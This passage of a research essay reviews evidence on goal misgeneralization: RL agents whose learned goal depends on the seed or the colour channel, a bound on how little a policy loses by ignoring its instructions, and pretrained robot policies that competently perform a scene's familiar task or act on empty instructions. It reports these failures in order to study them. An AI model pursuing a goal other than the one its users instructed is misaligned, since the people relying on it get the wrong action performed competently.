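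They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the training levels. To check competence, they measured how many steps each agent took to reach an object (about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one acting at random). Most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But when a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, since neither line was yellow.

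The explanation seems to be how a computer stores colour. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that uses the green channel detects a green line much as it did the yellow one, while an agent that uses the red channel misses the green line but detects a yellow gem. Both earn the same training reward, so the choice of channel is arbitrary.

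Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents against a black background and offered them a red line and a green line. Preferences split roughly evenly, and many agents had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. The color channel therefore matters a good deal, but it doesn't fully explain the choice. Among another 512 agents, trained to reach a white line, exactly one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

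None of these agents used a pretrained encoder. An encoder that responded to yellow things as such would probably stop the learned goal from depending on the colour channel by accident, but the agent could still learn to pursue either yellow things or lines. Jones and colleagues used three seeds per encoder, which is too few to reliably distinguish an effect of pretraining on goals from luck if the learned goal can vary this much with the seed.

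### When the instruction adds almost nothing

Training a policy with instructions that name the goal may not settle which goal it learns. Vision-language-action policies (VLAs) are robot policies that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. If the scenes in the training data nearly always reveal which instruction goes with them, a VLA can do well without using the words. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive a limit on how much such a policy loses by ignoring them.

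Let *a* be the action, *l* the instruction and *v* the view from the camera. The entropy H(*a*|*v*) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the view is known, measured here in bits. VLAs typically learn by imitation, and the training loss measures how improbable the policy makes the demonstrated actions. The lowest achievable average loss is H(*a*|*v*,*l*) for a policy that uses the instruction and H(*a*|*v*) for one that ignores it. The difference is the information that the instruction adds about the action, which is called conditional mutual information:

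I(*a*; *l* | *v*) = H(*a*|*v*) − H(*a*|*v*,*l*)

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also what the action adds about the instruction:

I(*a*; *l* | *v*) = H(*l*|*v*) − H(*l*|*v*,*a*)

The last term is the uncertainty about the instruction once both view and action are known, and it can't be negative. Dropping it gives the bound:

H(*a*|*v*) − H(*a*|*v*,*l*) ≤ H(*l*|*v*)

Ignoring the instruction therefore costs at most as much as the uncertainty about the instruction given the view.

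Suppose a scene comes with one instruction 95% of the time and another 5%, and the two require different actions. Then H(*l*|*v*) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A language-blind policy can come within 0.29 bits of the best possible loss in that scene by assigning the two actions probabilities of 95% and 5%. If a tester then gives the two instructions equally often, the same policy's average loss rises to about 2.2 bits, and a robot that always takes the likelier action will do the wrong task half the time.

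Xu and colleagues argue that robot datasets are usually lopsided in this way, because a recording with many frames has only one instruction. If a drawer is in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it. Recording every scene with several instructions would help less than one might expect, because once the arm is halfway to the bowl, the image shows which instruction the demonstrator was following. If two equally likely instructions are indistinguishable for the first 10 frames out of 100 and obvious afterwards, the instruction adds at most 0.1 bits per frame on average, even though the robot's actions in those 10 frames determine which task it performs.

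Xu and colleagues state that training ends up at the language-blind policy because it is simpler. But the bound only shows that a good language-blind policy exists, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem does for proxies. Even a small advantage from using language may eventually lead training to a policy that uses it.

What counts as simple also depends on the model's starting weights. A model that starts from random weights needs a lot of extra learning to work out what "bowl" refers to. A pretrained vision-language model already connects the word with bowls in an image, so learning to use the instruction might change the model less than learning which scene goes with which task. Robots built on such models still sometimes ignore their instructions, and we can't use the bound to predict how often.

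A later experiment by the same group suggests that the starting point of the rest of the policy also matters. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first used only images and actions to train the part of the policy that produces movements, then introduced language. In simulated pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, this preparation raised success from 56% to 84%. The robot data had the same shortage of varied instructions in both cases. But success also requires a good grasp, so some of the gain may not come from better instruction following.

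### What the starting weights can decide

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, work out the role of the starting weights exactly for a simple classifier, logistic regression. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the training inputs vary only in some directions, and call the space of those directions W. If the training loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

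final weights = (a part within W, fixed by the data) + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to W)

Every training step moves the weights along some combination of the training inputs, so the weights keep their initial values along directions that never occur in those inputs.

A simplified version of CoinRun with two inputs shows what this means for goals. The first input is the direction of the coin and the second is the direction of the level's end, with +1 for right and −1 for left. A classifier gives each input a weight, and the agent moves right when the weighted sum is positive. The two inputs are always equal in training, so the data determine only the sum of the weights and leave the difference between them at its initial value. If the coin is then placed on the left and the end on the right, the weighted sum becomes the end weight minus the coin weight, and the agent moves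 toward whichever had the larger initial weight. If some training levels put the coin and the end in different directions, the data determine both weights, whatever their initial values.

Deep networks are more complicated than this, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classification. They used 78 models trained from scratch to estimate how well a model with a given ordinary accuracy should do on shifted images, then measured how far 55 pretrained models exceeded that estimate. Some exceeded it by a lot on sketches of the ImageNet categories, but the largest gain on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs that closely resembles the original, was 1.8 percentage points.

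Cohen-Wang and colleagues also constructed their own shifts. Pretraining helped substantially when the test images had a colour tint that never occurred in training. It gave almost no extra robustness when a tint had accompanied the correct label in training but no longer did in the test, even though the test contained nothing new. The pretrained models evidently relied on the tint about as much as models without pretraining did. They conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize to unfamiliar inputs but doesn't correct a bias in the fine-tuning data.

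By that rule, pretraining should have the most influence over an agent's goal when the training levels never separate the goal from the proxy. If a few levels do separate them, the data should matter more, and changing the data may take little effort. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model to classify hair colour on just 64 examples, chosen to remove the bias. The resulting model was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs.

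### Features that are easy to use

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen studied networks that could use either of two equally predictive image features. The networks typically favoured the feature that was easier to read out of the untrained network with a simple linear rule. When training starts from a pretrained network instead, other features may be easier to read out.

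According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a feature's influence on a pretrained model's decisions can be predicted from how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. The 2023 paper found that reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produced the CoinRun agents, is also biased towards easily extracted features.

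Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in training, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract and use it. They generated data in which they could vary each independently, for example by enlarging one of two coloured shapes in an image. Networks relied more on the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and sometimes even when it was less predictive. In one test, a ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape although the smaller one was more predictive.

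They also derived an approximate rule for a wide two-layer network, using several approximations. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For example, if one feature has three times the availability of another but half the μ, the network is more sensitive to the first. A purely linear network doesn't have this bias.

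In natural images, a shortcut's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the correct label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The measured availability of a shortcut rose with that correlation.

### Two opposite predictions

In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level predict reward equally well throughout training. By Hermann and colleagues' rule, the agent should learn to pursue whichever is more available, so pretraining's effect on the goal depends on how it changes their relative availability. If it makes both three times as easy to use, the agent will perceive better but learn the same goal as before.

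Pretraining may well favour the intended goal. Running right takes little perception, so a better encoder can't make it much easier, but a pretrained coin detector could make going for the coin much easier. The best support comes from language. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then tested whether they generalized by linguistic features or by superficial ones. Models with little pretraining already represented the linguistic features but still had a strong bias towards the superficial ones. A bias towards the linguistic features emerged only with much more pretraining. The Waterbirds measurements give weaker support from vision, since a ResNet-18 without pretraining was less affected by the bird itself than a pretrained one.

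Pretraining may instead supply a more convenient proxy for the intended goal. Suppose a robot learns to fetch a mug that always stands beside the sink. A network trained from scratch in a few kitchens may never form a feature for sinks. A pretrained encoder probably already has one, which makes "take whatever is next to the sink" an easy rule to learn. Following that rule would look more purposeful than preferring the green channel. Hermann and colleagues found that ImageNet-pretrained models also relied on the background in Waterbirds, and the tint experiments provide similar evidence. However, these models are all classifiers, so the results show which cues a pretrained network uses but are only indirect evidence of what a pretrained agent would pursue.

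## Robot policies that carry out the wrong task

Robots provide more direct evidence than classifiers, because a clean grasp of the wrong object shows both which object the arm was reaching for and that it was able to grasp it. In several studies from 2026, researchers kept a familiar scene and changed the instruction. Policies built on pretrained models mostly performed the task previously paired with the scene, and often did it well. But none of these studies included a matching policy trained from scratch, so they don't show how much pretraining contributed to this behavior.

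### The policies and the simulator

A VLA usually starts as a vision-language model. Its developers add a component, often called an action expert, that outputs movements, and train the result on recordings of robots at work. Somebody then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of demonstrations of particular tasks on a particular robot. The finished policy typically outputs a short sequence of movements, takes in new camera images, and repeats.

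Three VLAs come up repeatedly below. OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters and learned from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings. π0 has about 3 billion parameters, and π0.5 is an improved version whose pretraining mixed robot data with other kinds of data.

Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulator with a single robot arm. *PriorVLA* (2026) describes LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each. Spatial varies where things are, Object varies which food item the arm must put in a container, Goal has different operations in one shared scene, and Long has tasks with several steps. The image alone is enough to identify the task in every suite except Goal, because each training scene in the other three goes with a single task.

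All three VLAs succeed in more than 94% of episodes on average in the standard LIBERO test. The test repeats the training tasks, so these results are weak evidence that the VLAs use the instruction.

### New instructions in familiar scenes

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but gives the robot a different, feasible task. The new task may involve an object that used to be part of the background, another object in the scene, a new target in a multi-step task, or an object that never appeared in fine-tuning. Each policy attempted each of the 50 tasks 50 times.

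Each policy gets a "faithful" score, the rate at which it does the instructed task, and a "biased" score, the rate at which it does the scene's old training task instead. Fang and colleagues report both scores for completing the task and for merely touching the relevant object. The completion rates below are averages over the four suites and include a fourth policy, X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters. The last column divides the biased score by the sum of the two scores, on the assumption that few episodes complete both tasks.

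| Policy | Instructed task completed | Old task completed | Old task as a share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | over 99% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 82% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 82% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% | 74% |

If completing some task counts as competence, the last column estimates the share of competent episodes that are goal failures, which is very high for all four policies. For π0.5, completing the old task also accounts for about 70% of all failures (60.9 out of 86.8).

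π0.5 touched the instructed object in 30.8% of episodes but completed the instructed task in only 13.2%, so in at least some of its failures the arm reached the right object but couldn't finish the task. X-VLA's results on the new multi-step tasks were an exception to its average. It completed 47.6% of them and reverted to the old tasks only 9.1% of the time.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same behaviour with a simpler change. They replaced only the name of the object to pick up, and the new object was always visible and within reach. In LIBERO-Object, all four policies went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Two of the four were world-action models, which also learn to predict future video frames, so this extra training evidently didn't fix the problem. On physical robots, π0.5 went for the old object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T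 N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, in 94.2%.

The stricter definition of goal failure requires that the agent could have achieved the intended goal. The simulated half of this experiment helps to check this, because every replacement object in LIBERO-Object was a target somewhere in the training data. The policies had therefore practised picking up each one, though not in the scene where it served as the replacement.

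*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* comes closest to measuring how often each kind of failure occurs. Its researchers changed instructions or scenes in ways meant to expose wrong-task behaviour, ran the π0.5 policy 381 times, and labelled what the arm did. The arm repeated a familiar behaviour in 69% of the runs, followed the changed request at least approximately in 27%, and moved incoherently in 4%. GR00T N1.7 repeated a familiar behaviour in 73% of its runs and followed the request in 14%. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and mostly agreed about which showed familiar behaviour (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

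With two of the changes, the familiar behaviour could still be correct, so not all of the 69% were failures. Without those two, the familiar behaviour occurred in 87% of 291 runs. But these percentages depend on which changes the researchers chose, and they don't estimate how often a robot in ordinary use would do the wrong task.

π0.5 used its camera to guide the arm rather than replaying a recorded movement. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and then shifted them, the arm accurately tracked the wrong object, the one that had taken the target's place, in all nine runs.

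Policies differ in where they wrongly send the arm. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), some policies return to the location from the scene's old task, while the π models go to where the newly requested object was during training. This difference suggests that the errors have different internal causes.

### Taking the old target away

Fang and colleagues tested whether the policies couldn't do the new tasks and fell back on what they knew. They removed the old target object from the scenes in which the new target had been a background object, and kept the instructions the same. Average success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the share of episodes in which the arm touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%.

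In a fair number of episodes, the policy could do the task but didn't, because a more familiar object was available. This is about as clear as evidence for a goal failure gets with these systems. However, the policies still failed 60% of the time when that object was removed, and they differed a lot. Removing it raised π0.5's success rate from 24.4% to 54.4%, but OpenVLA-OFT's only from 1.1% to 14.4%. Most of OpenVLA-OFT's wrong-task runs in these scenes might therefore count as capability failures under the stricter definition, even though they look just as purposeful.

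Fang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without retraining the VLA. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes two actions from the same image, one with the instruction (*a*_cond) and one without it (*a*_uncond). It then exaggerates the difference:

*a* = *a*_uncond + ω(*a*_cond − *a*_uncond)

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm left, towards the old target, without an instruction, and 6 cm left with an instruction that names an object on the right. The instruction shifts the movement by 4 cm, too little to change the outcome. With ω = 1.5, the arm moves 4 cm left, and with ω = 3 it moves 2 cm right. A large ω can also exaggerate differences unrelated to the choice of object, and Fang and colleagues found that too much guidance made manipulation less accurate.

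The better version of the method uses a separate policy, fine-tuned without language, to supply *a*_uncond. It raised π0.5's success on the instructed tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and cut its completions of the old tasks from 60.9% to 36.2%. OpenVLA-OFT's completions of the old tasks fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, but its success only rose from 0.4% to 2.1%. Most of the lost wrong-task completions became other kinds of failure, so goal failures can fall without a similar rise in success. That could still be safer, since an arm that finishes nothing may do less damage than one that finishes the wrong task.

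### Counting failures on a real robot

Fang and colleagues' experiments with a physical arm allow a more complete count, because they recorded what the arm went for in every trial. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene. The other two tasks in the scene got one demonstration each, or none if they involved unfamiliar objects. Across six scenes with single-step tasks, there were twelve of these little-practised instructions and ten trials of each. Adding up the published results gives:

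| What the arm did | Trials out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Completed the instructed task | 46 |
| Went for the wrong object or destination | 37 |
| Went for the right one and failed | 35 |
| Stayed idle or showed no clear target | 2 |

In half of the 74 failures, the arm went for a wrong target, and nearly all the rest were execution failures. The arm succeeded in 32 of its 37 attempts at a wrong target, but in only 46 of its 81 attempts at the right one. That makes sense if the wrong targets were mostly the practised ones, and about two-thirds of them were. In the remaining third, the arm went for the scene's other little-practised target, for example taking a can from a plate when told to take the one in a bowl. A habit of doing the scene's usual task can't explain those errors, which may come from a failure to link words such as "bowl" to the right part of the image.

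The mix also varied widely between scenes. π0.5 took the familiar middle cup in 15 of 20 trials when asked for the left-hand or right-hand one. But it went for the Coke used in training only once in 20 trials when asked for a can of Sprite or Fanta. Each instruction had only ten trials, so I would not put much weight on the overall 50%.

Longer tasks produced a different kind of wrong behaviour. The robot had been trained to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple there, it also added the banana in eight of ten trials.

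### Doing well without the instruction

Fang and colleagues also deleted the instruction in the ordinary LIBERO test to see how well the policies would do from the images alone. On average, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of episodes and π0.5 in 51.7%, but π0 succeeded in only 18.5%. On the Goal suite, all three succeeded in only 3.4% to 10.2% of episodes because the image there doesn't identify the task.

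In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a policy that never received instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version with language. On LIBERO-Object it did slightly better than the version with language (99.6% against 98.8%), but on LIBERO-Goal it did far worse (9.8% against 97.4%).

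This is strong evidence about the benchmarks but weaker evidence about VLAs, because a policy that receives instructions may use them even when it could succeed without them. Removing the instructions from a policy trained with them is a better test of whether it uses them, and π0's large drop in performance suggests that it used language to some extent.

Lian and colleagues' third experiment illustrates the difference. They trained policies on two large, varied sets of robot recordings and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings. The vision-only policy's training loss was 0.13, over 60% higher than the 0.08 of the version with language, though they call the two comparable. In the simulator, the vision-only policy almost never succeeded. Lian and colleagues present this as key evidence that VLAs take a visual shortcut. But their ordinary VLA,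 trained on the same data, succeeded in 55.2% of the simulator trials, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut alone.

### Acting when there is nothing to do

A robot that receives no instruction should presumably stay still. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether six trained policies would do so in the kitchen scene of LIBERO-Goal. They ran each policy for 200 episodes with an empty instruction, and the arm started moving in every episode. Five of the policies completed some task in the scene in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, and π0.5 had the highest rate. The sixth, a small VLA called SmolVLA, completed almost no tasks but touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 episodes.

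When given an empty instruction, each policy tended to complete particular tasks. π0.5 mostly put the bowl on the plate, for example, while Nvidia's own version of GR00T N1.7 mostly put it on top of the cabinet. The instructions "do something" and "xxx" led to the same tasks. Jang and colleagues also gave impossible requests, such as "eat the cream cheese", to two versions of GR00T N1.7, which completed an unrequested task in 61.0% and 73.0% of episodes.

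The training data explain much of this. Every demonstration began with an instruction and ended with the completed task, so none required the robot to wait. Doing the requested task always matched doing some task during training, and the two differed only when the request was missing or impossible.

Jang and colleagues added a sentence before the instruction telling the robot not to move unless it had a task. This stopped none of the six policies, and three of them carried out more unrequested tasks. The researchers also tested a gate that holds the arm still if the first movements planned with and without the instruction are nearly the same. It worked for five of the policies, but with π0.5 it blocked 22% of genuine instructions and let 34% of the "xxx" episodes through.

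Fine-tuning also helped. Jang and colleagues replaced 15% of the instructions in a small training set with empty, vague or random text and made holding still the correct response. The three resulting policies completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes with such inputs, although the arm often drifted under two of the policies. By the stricter definition, this supports calling the original behaviour a goal failure, since a little fine-tuning stopped it. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the same policies still completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes.

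The most important result for the question of pretraining is that both versions of GR00T N1.7 usually followed a changed instruction in Jang and colleagues' test. Given the instruction for a different task from the same kitchen, they completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. In Jiang and colleagues' LIBERO-Object test, however, a GR00T N1.7 policy went for the old target 96.5% of the time. The same kind of pretrained model can thus follow a changed instruction almost always or almost never. By Xu and colleagues' bound, a policy that ignores language is penalized very little in training when each scene has one task, and potentially a lot when ten tasks share a scene.

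The two tests aren't perfectly matched, because the kitchen instructions all came with demonstrations in that kitchen, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked for combinations of scene and object that the policy had never practised. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that π0.5 often responded to genuinely new instructions in LIBERO-Goal by carrying out another task it had learned there. The policies seem to use language to choose among practised tasks more readily than to compose a new one.

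### Picking one object out of five

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tried to separate the skill of grasping from the choice of what to grasp. In their simulation, a table holds an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker, and the robot must grasp the one named in the instruction. They fine-tuned SmolVLA and π0.5 on demonstrations by reinforcement-learning agents that were given the objects' exact positions.

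They recorded three things over 100 episodes: whether the arm held the named object at the end, whether it grasped any object at any point, and whether it ended within 5 cm of the named object. In one experiment, each object appeared in three of five regions of the table during training, and in the other two only at test time. Other experiments varied how widely the objects were scattered, from small regions like those in LIBERO up to the whole table. These are some of the results for SmolVLA:

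| Test | Grasped the named object | Grasped anything | Ended near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs of object and region | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held-out pairs | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Five objects, small regions | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Five objects, medium regions | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Five objects, anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| One object, anywhere on the table | 15% | 24% | 38% |

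The held-out pairs give the best evidence that the policy pursued a wrong goal. Success fell to zero, and the arm almost never ended near the named object, although it had learned to grasp that object elsewhere and to reach that region for other objects. It still grasped something in 31% of episodes. SmolVLA had apparently learned to go to a particular place for each word instead of finding the object.

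Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can still grasp but have lost the ability to choose. I think this overstates their results. Even with the held-out pairs, the arm grasped nothing in 69% of episodes, compared with 43% for the familiar ones. When objects could be anywhere on the table, it grasped something in only 12% of episodes, down from 98% when they were confined to small regions, so the skill wasn't robust there. Emukpere and colleagues themselves describe smooth, confident motions towards seemingly arbitrary places, with an occasional grasp by chance. The arm has learned a smooth movement, but it is hard to call closing on empty table competence in the sense that goal misgeneralization requires.

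When there was only one object, and so no target to choose, success rose from 2% to 15%. Emukpere and colleagues take this as confirmation that the failures came from choosing the target. But the arm still failed 85% of the time. Some of the failures with five objects must be due to choice, but more seem to be due to finding and grasping things in unfamiliar places. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no real difference to SmolVLA and raised π0.5's success only from 4% to 6%.

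With medium regions, most failures were in execution. The arm ended near the right object in 93% of episodes but grasped anything in only 48%. In many failures on INT-ACT, another robot benchmark, the arm also finds the right object but mishandles it. How the tester rearranges the table can therefore change which kind of failure is most common, even with the same pretrained model.

### Whether pretraining is responsible

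Pretrained robot policies clearly often carry out the wrong task competently, at least when a familiar scene comes with an unfamiliar request. This doesn't show that pretraining is the cause. A network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations could also learn to perform whichever task they pair with a scene, perhaps more readily, since it would start without any language training.

The closest comparison is between π0 and π0.5, since the later model had broader pretraining. On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 completed both the old task (60.9% against 45.0%) and the instructed task more often than π0, and the old task made up 82% of all completed tasks for both models. This would be expected if π0.5 is more capable and so shows the same preference in more episodes, so its higher rate on the old task does not by itself show that broader pretraining made its goals worse.

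Even that reading is weakly supported. The old task's share was lower for π0.5 in three of the four suites but much higher in the suite with background objects, at 70% compared with 36% for the other model. The two models also differ in more than their pretraining.

The evidence for the influence of the fine-tuning data is better. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four of the little-practised tasks on the physical arm. π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 8 with one per task, and 22 with two. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports a similar effect from demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. Together with a training method that pairs them, these demonstrations raised a real robot's success with objects in new positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. The pretrained model was available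 in every case, but what it learned to pursue still depended heavily on a few informative examples.

Pretraining probably did contribute to the choice of target. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations of picking up a cup, with none of picking up a Rubik's cube or a basketball. It still picked up the Rubik's cube in five of ten trials and the basketball in six. A policy trained from scratch on those demonstrations would probably not be able to identify a basketball, and might well pick up the cup every time it was told to fetch one. That would produce ten wrong-object runs, compared with π0.5's three, but under the stricter definition they would be capability failures.

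## Robot policies that find the right object and fail to handle it

A policy can also reach for the right object and then fail to handle it. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that policies built on VLMs usually failed this way on the INT-ACT benchmark. (This is Irving Fang, not the Yu Fang who led the LIBERO-CF study.) These results are the strongest robot evidence against the conjecture, which more or less assumes that an agent with better perception can act on what it perceives.

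### How INT-ACT scores an episode

INT-ACT extends SimplerEnv from four tasks to 50. In each task, a simulated arm must pick up one object and put it on or in another, such as a carrot on a plate. Some of the new tasks use objects that never appear in BridgeV2, the large collection of robot recordings used for fine-tuning. Others reword the instruction or put irrelevant objects on the table, and the hardest tasks do both. Each policy attempted every task from 24 starting arrangements with three random seeds, for a total of 72 episodes per task and 3,600 per policy.

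Fang, Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the gripper ever came within 5 cm of the target object, whether it grasped that object, and whether it completed the task. They call the first score "intention", but it only measures where the gripper went, so "approach" is a safer name.

The tests included two versions of π0. One started from the released π0, which had already been trained on a large amount of robot data, and the other learned robot control from BridgeV2 alone. The tests also included SpatialVLA and Magma, which like π0 are built on vision-language models (VLMs), and two sizes of Octo, an older robot policy without a VLM.

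A successful episode should always include approaching the right object. If the arm approaches that object in a share *A* of episodes and succeeds in a share *S*, then (*A* − *S*) / (1 − *S*) of all failures happen after a correct approach. For the BridgeV2-only π0, that is 40.6 out of 51.1, or about 79%. The last column below gives this share for each policy.

| Policy | Approached | Grasped | Succeeded | Failures that followed a correct approach |
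|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, BridgeV2 only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% | 79% |
| π0, fine-tuned | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% | 78% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% | 81% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% | 61% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 40% |
| Octo Small | 31.5% | 13.9% | 1.6% | 30% |

The VLM-based policies mostly failed after reaching the right object, while Octo mostly failed before. If a missed approach means the arm chose another target, this is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

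Unfamiliarity with objects explains little of the policy's grasping failures. The fine-tuned π0 grasped a Coke can, which isn't in BridgeV2, in 90% of episodes, but a carrot, which is common there, in only 61%. Details that should have been irrelevant also affected grasping. When the carrot had to go on a ramekin instead of a plate, the same policy grasped it in only 49% of episodes. When the instruction described a spoon by its appearance instead of naming it, the arm still approached the spoon in 92% of episodes, but its grasp rate fell from 67% to 15%.

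### What the comparison with Octo can show

All of these policies had some pretraining. Even the BridgeV2-only π0, which Fang, Zhang and colleagues call "scratch", started from PaliGemma, the same pretrained VLM as the released π0. The two versions differ in their robot pretraining, so comparing them doesn't show what training on images and text contributed. The version with more robot pretraining did worse, but this may not be due to the pretraining, because the researchers had fitted the other version's inputs and outputs to this particular robot and found that this improved its performance.

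Octo is a poor control as well. It has 27 million or 93 million parameters, compared with about 3 billion for π0, and it uses a pretrained text encoder. It also ran without fine-tuning on BridgeV2. The lack of fine-tuning probably matters least, because preliminary trials suggested Octo did slightly better without it, and Magma, which also ran without it, still approached the right object in 85.4% of episodes.

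A larger problem is that a missed approach may not mean the policy had a different goal. In many of the tasks, the table holds only the object to pick up and its destination, so the policy has hardly anything else to choose. When Octo Base had to put a nut on a plate, it approached the nut in just 5.6% of episodes and never moved the plate. It seems unable to find its way to the nut, and its behavior shows no sign of another objective.

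Fang, Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether the arm moved any object other than its target. This is a better sign that the policy went for the wrong object, though it also counts accidental knocks. Averaged over the 50 tasks, both versions of π0 moved a wrong object in about 7% of episodes, SpatialVLA in 6%, Magma in 4%, Octo Base in 2% and Octo Small in 1%. If all those episodes failed, they account for about 13% of the BridgeV2-only π0's failures and less than 3% of Octo Base's.

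On this measure, the VLM-based policies go for wrong objects more often than Octo does, both per episode and as a share of failures. This fits with masking, since Octo rarely acts well enough to reveal any preference. The result also means that INT-ACT doesn't clearly refute the claim that goal failures make up a larger share of a pretrained policy's failures. But INT-ACT does show that goal failures can remain a small minority even when a policy nearly always gets to the right place.

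The 79% may also overstate how many failures were execution failures. The approach score covers only the object to pick up. About a third of the BridgeV2-only π0's failures came after it had grasped that object, when the arm could have dropped it or carried it to the wrong destination. Another 45% came after the arm approached the object but did not grasp it. These are the most likely to be execution failures, although an arm heading elsewhere could pass within 5 cm of the right object by chance.

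### Rabbits and oranges

Four tasks involving orange juice accounted for about 70% of the wrong-object episodes for the fine-tuned π0 and about 80% for the BridgeV2-only version.

With only a box of orange juice and a plate on the table, the fine-tuned π0 approached the box in 87.5% of episodes and put it on the plate in 30.6%. Fang, Zhang and colleagues then added an orange. The same policy approached the juice in 1.4% of episodes, never put it on the plate, and moved a wrong object in 77.8%. The BridgeV2-only π0 moved a wrong object in 73.6% of episodes, SpatialVLA and Magma in 50% each, and the two Octo models in 29.2% and 8.3%. Another version of the task used "not" or "don't" to rule out an irrelevant object. The fine-tuned π0 still moved a wrong object in 78% of those episodes, compared with 21% for Magma.

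In the other case, the instruction called a carrot the rabbit's favourite vegetable. The fine-tuned π0 approached the carrot in 87.5% of episodes and moved something else in only 2.8%. After the researchers put a toy rabbit on the table, the approach rate fell to 33.3% and the wrong-object rate rose to 51.4%. With the rabbit there, Magma still approached the carrot in 88.9% of episodes and never moved a wrong object. Adding paraphrased instructions to π0's fine-tuning data didn't help, even though PaliGemma could work out the riddle before its robot training.

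These policies seem to follow a word in the instruction to whatever object best matches it. It is less clear whether that makes their failures goal failures, because the wrong-object score doesn't distinguish an arm that knocks an orange from one that shows more competence by putting it neatly on the plate. The fine-tuned π0 could sometimes deliver the juice when it was alone with the plate, which counts towards meeting the stricter definition. But the policy could approach the juice without recognizing it as orange juice, because there was nothing else to pick up.

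The mix of failure types varies widely across INT-ACT's tasks. The fine-tuned π0 had approached the right object in 98% of its failures on the four original tasks, but in only 32% of its failures on the five tasks that combine an indirect description with irrelevant objects.

### Why INT-ACT and LIBERO-CF point in opposite directions

Most INT-ACT tasks change the objects or the wording but require much the same arm movement. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* distinguishes such changes from those that require a new movement, such as swapping two objects or asking for a different task. A policy that simply put the loose object on the other one would approach the right object in many INT-ACT tasks without using the instruction.

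In LIBERO-CF, the policy is told to do one task in a scene where it can still do another that it practised heavily in training, so it can fail by doing the practised task instead. The INT-ACT tasks with an orange come closest to this, although a word draws the arm to the orange, while the old LIBERO target draws it because of past demonstrations in that scene.

The experiment in which Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the old target from LIBERO-CF scenes tests this explanation fairly directly. The same calculation works on their results, with touching the right object in place of coming within 5 cm of it:

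| Policy | Failures after touching the right object, old target present | Same, old target removed |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 56% | 85% |
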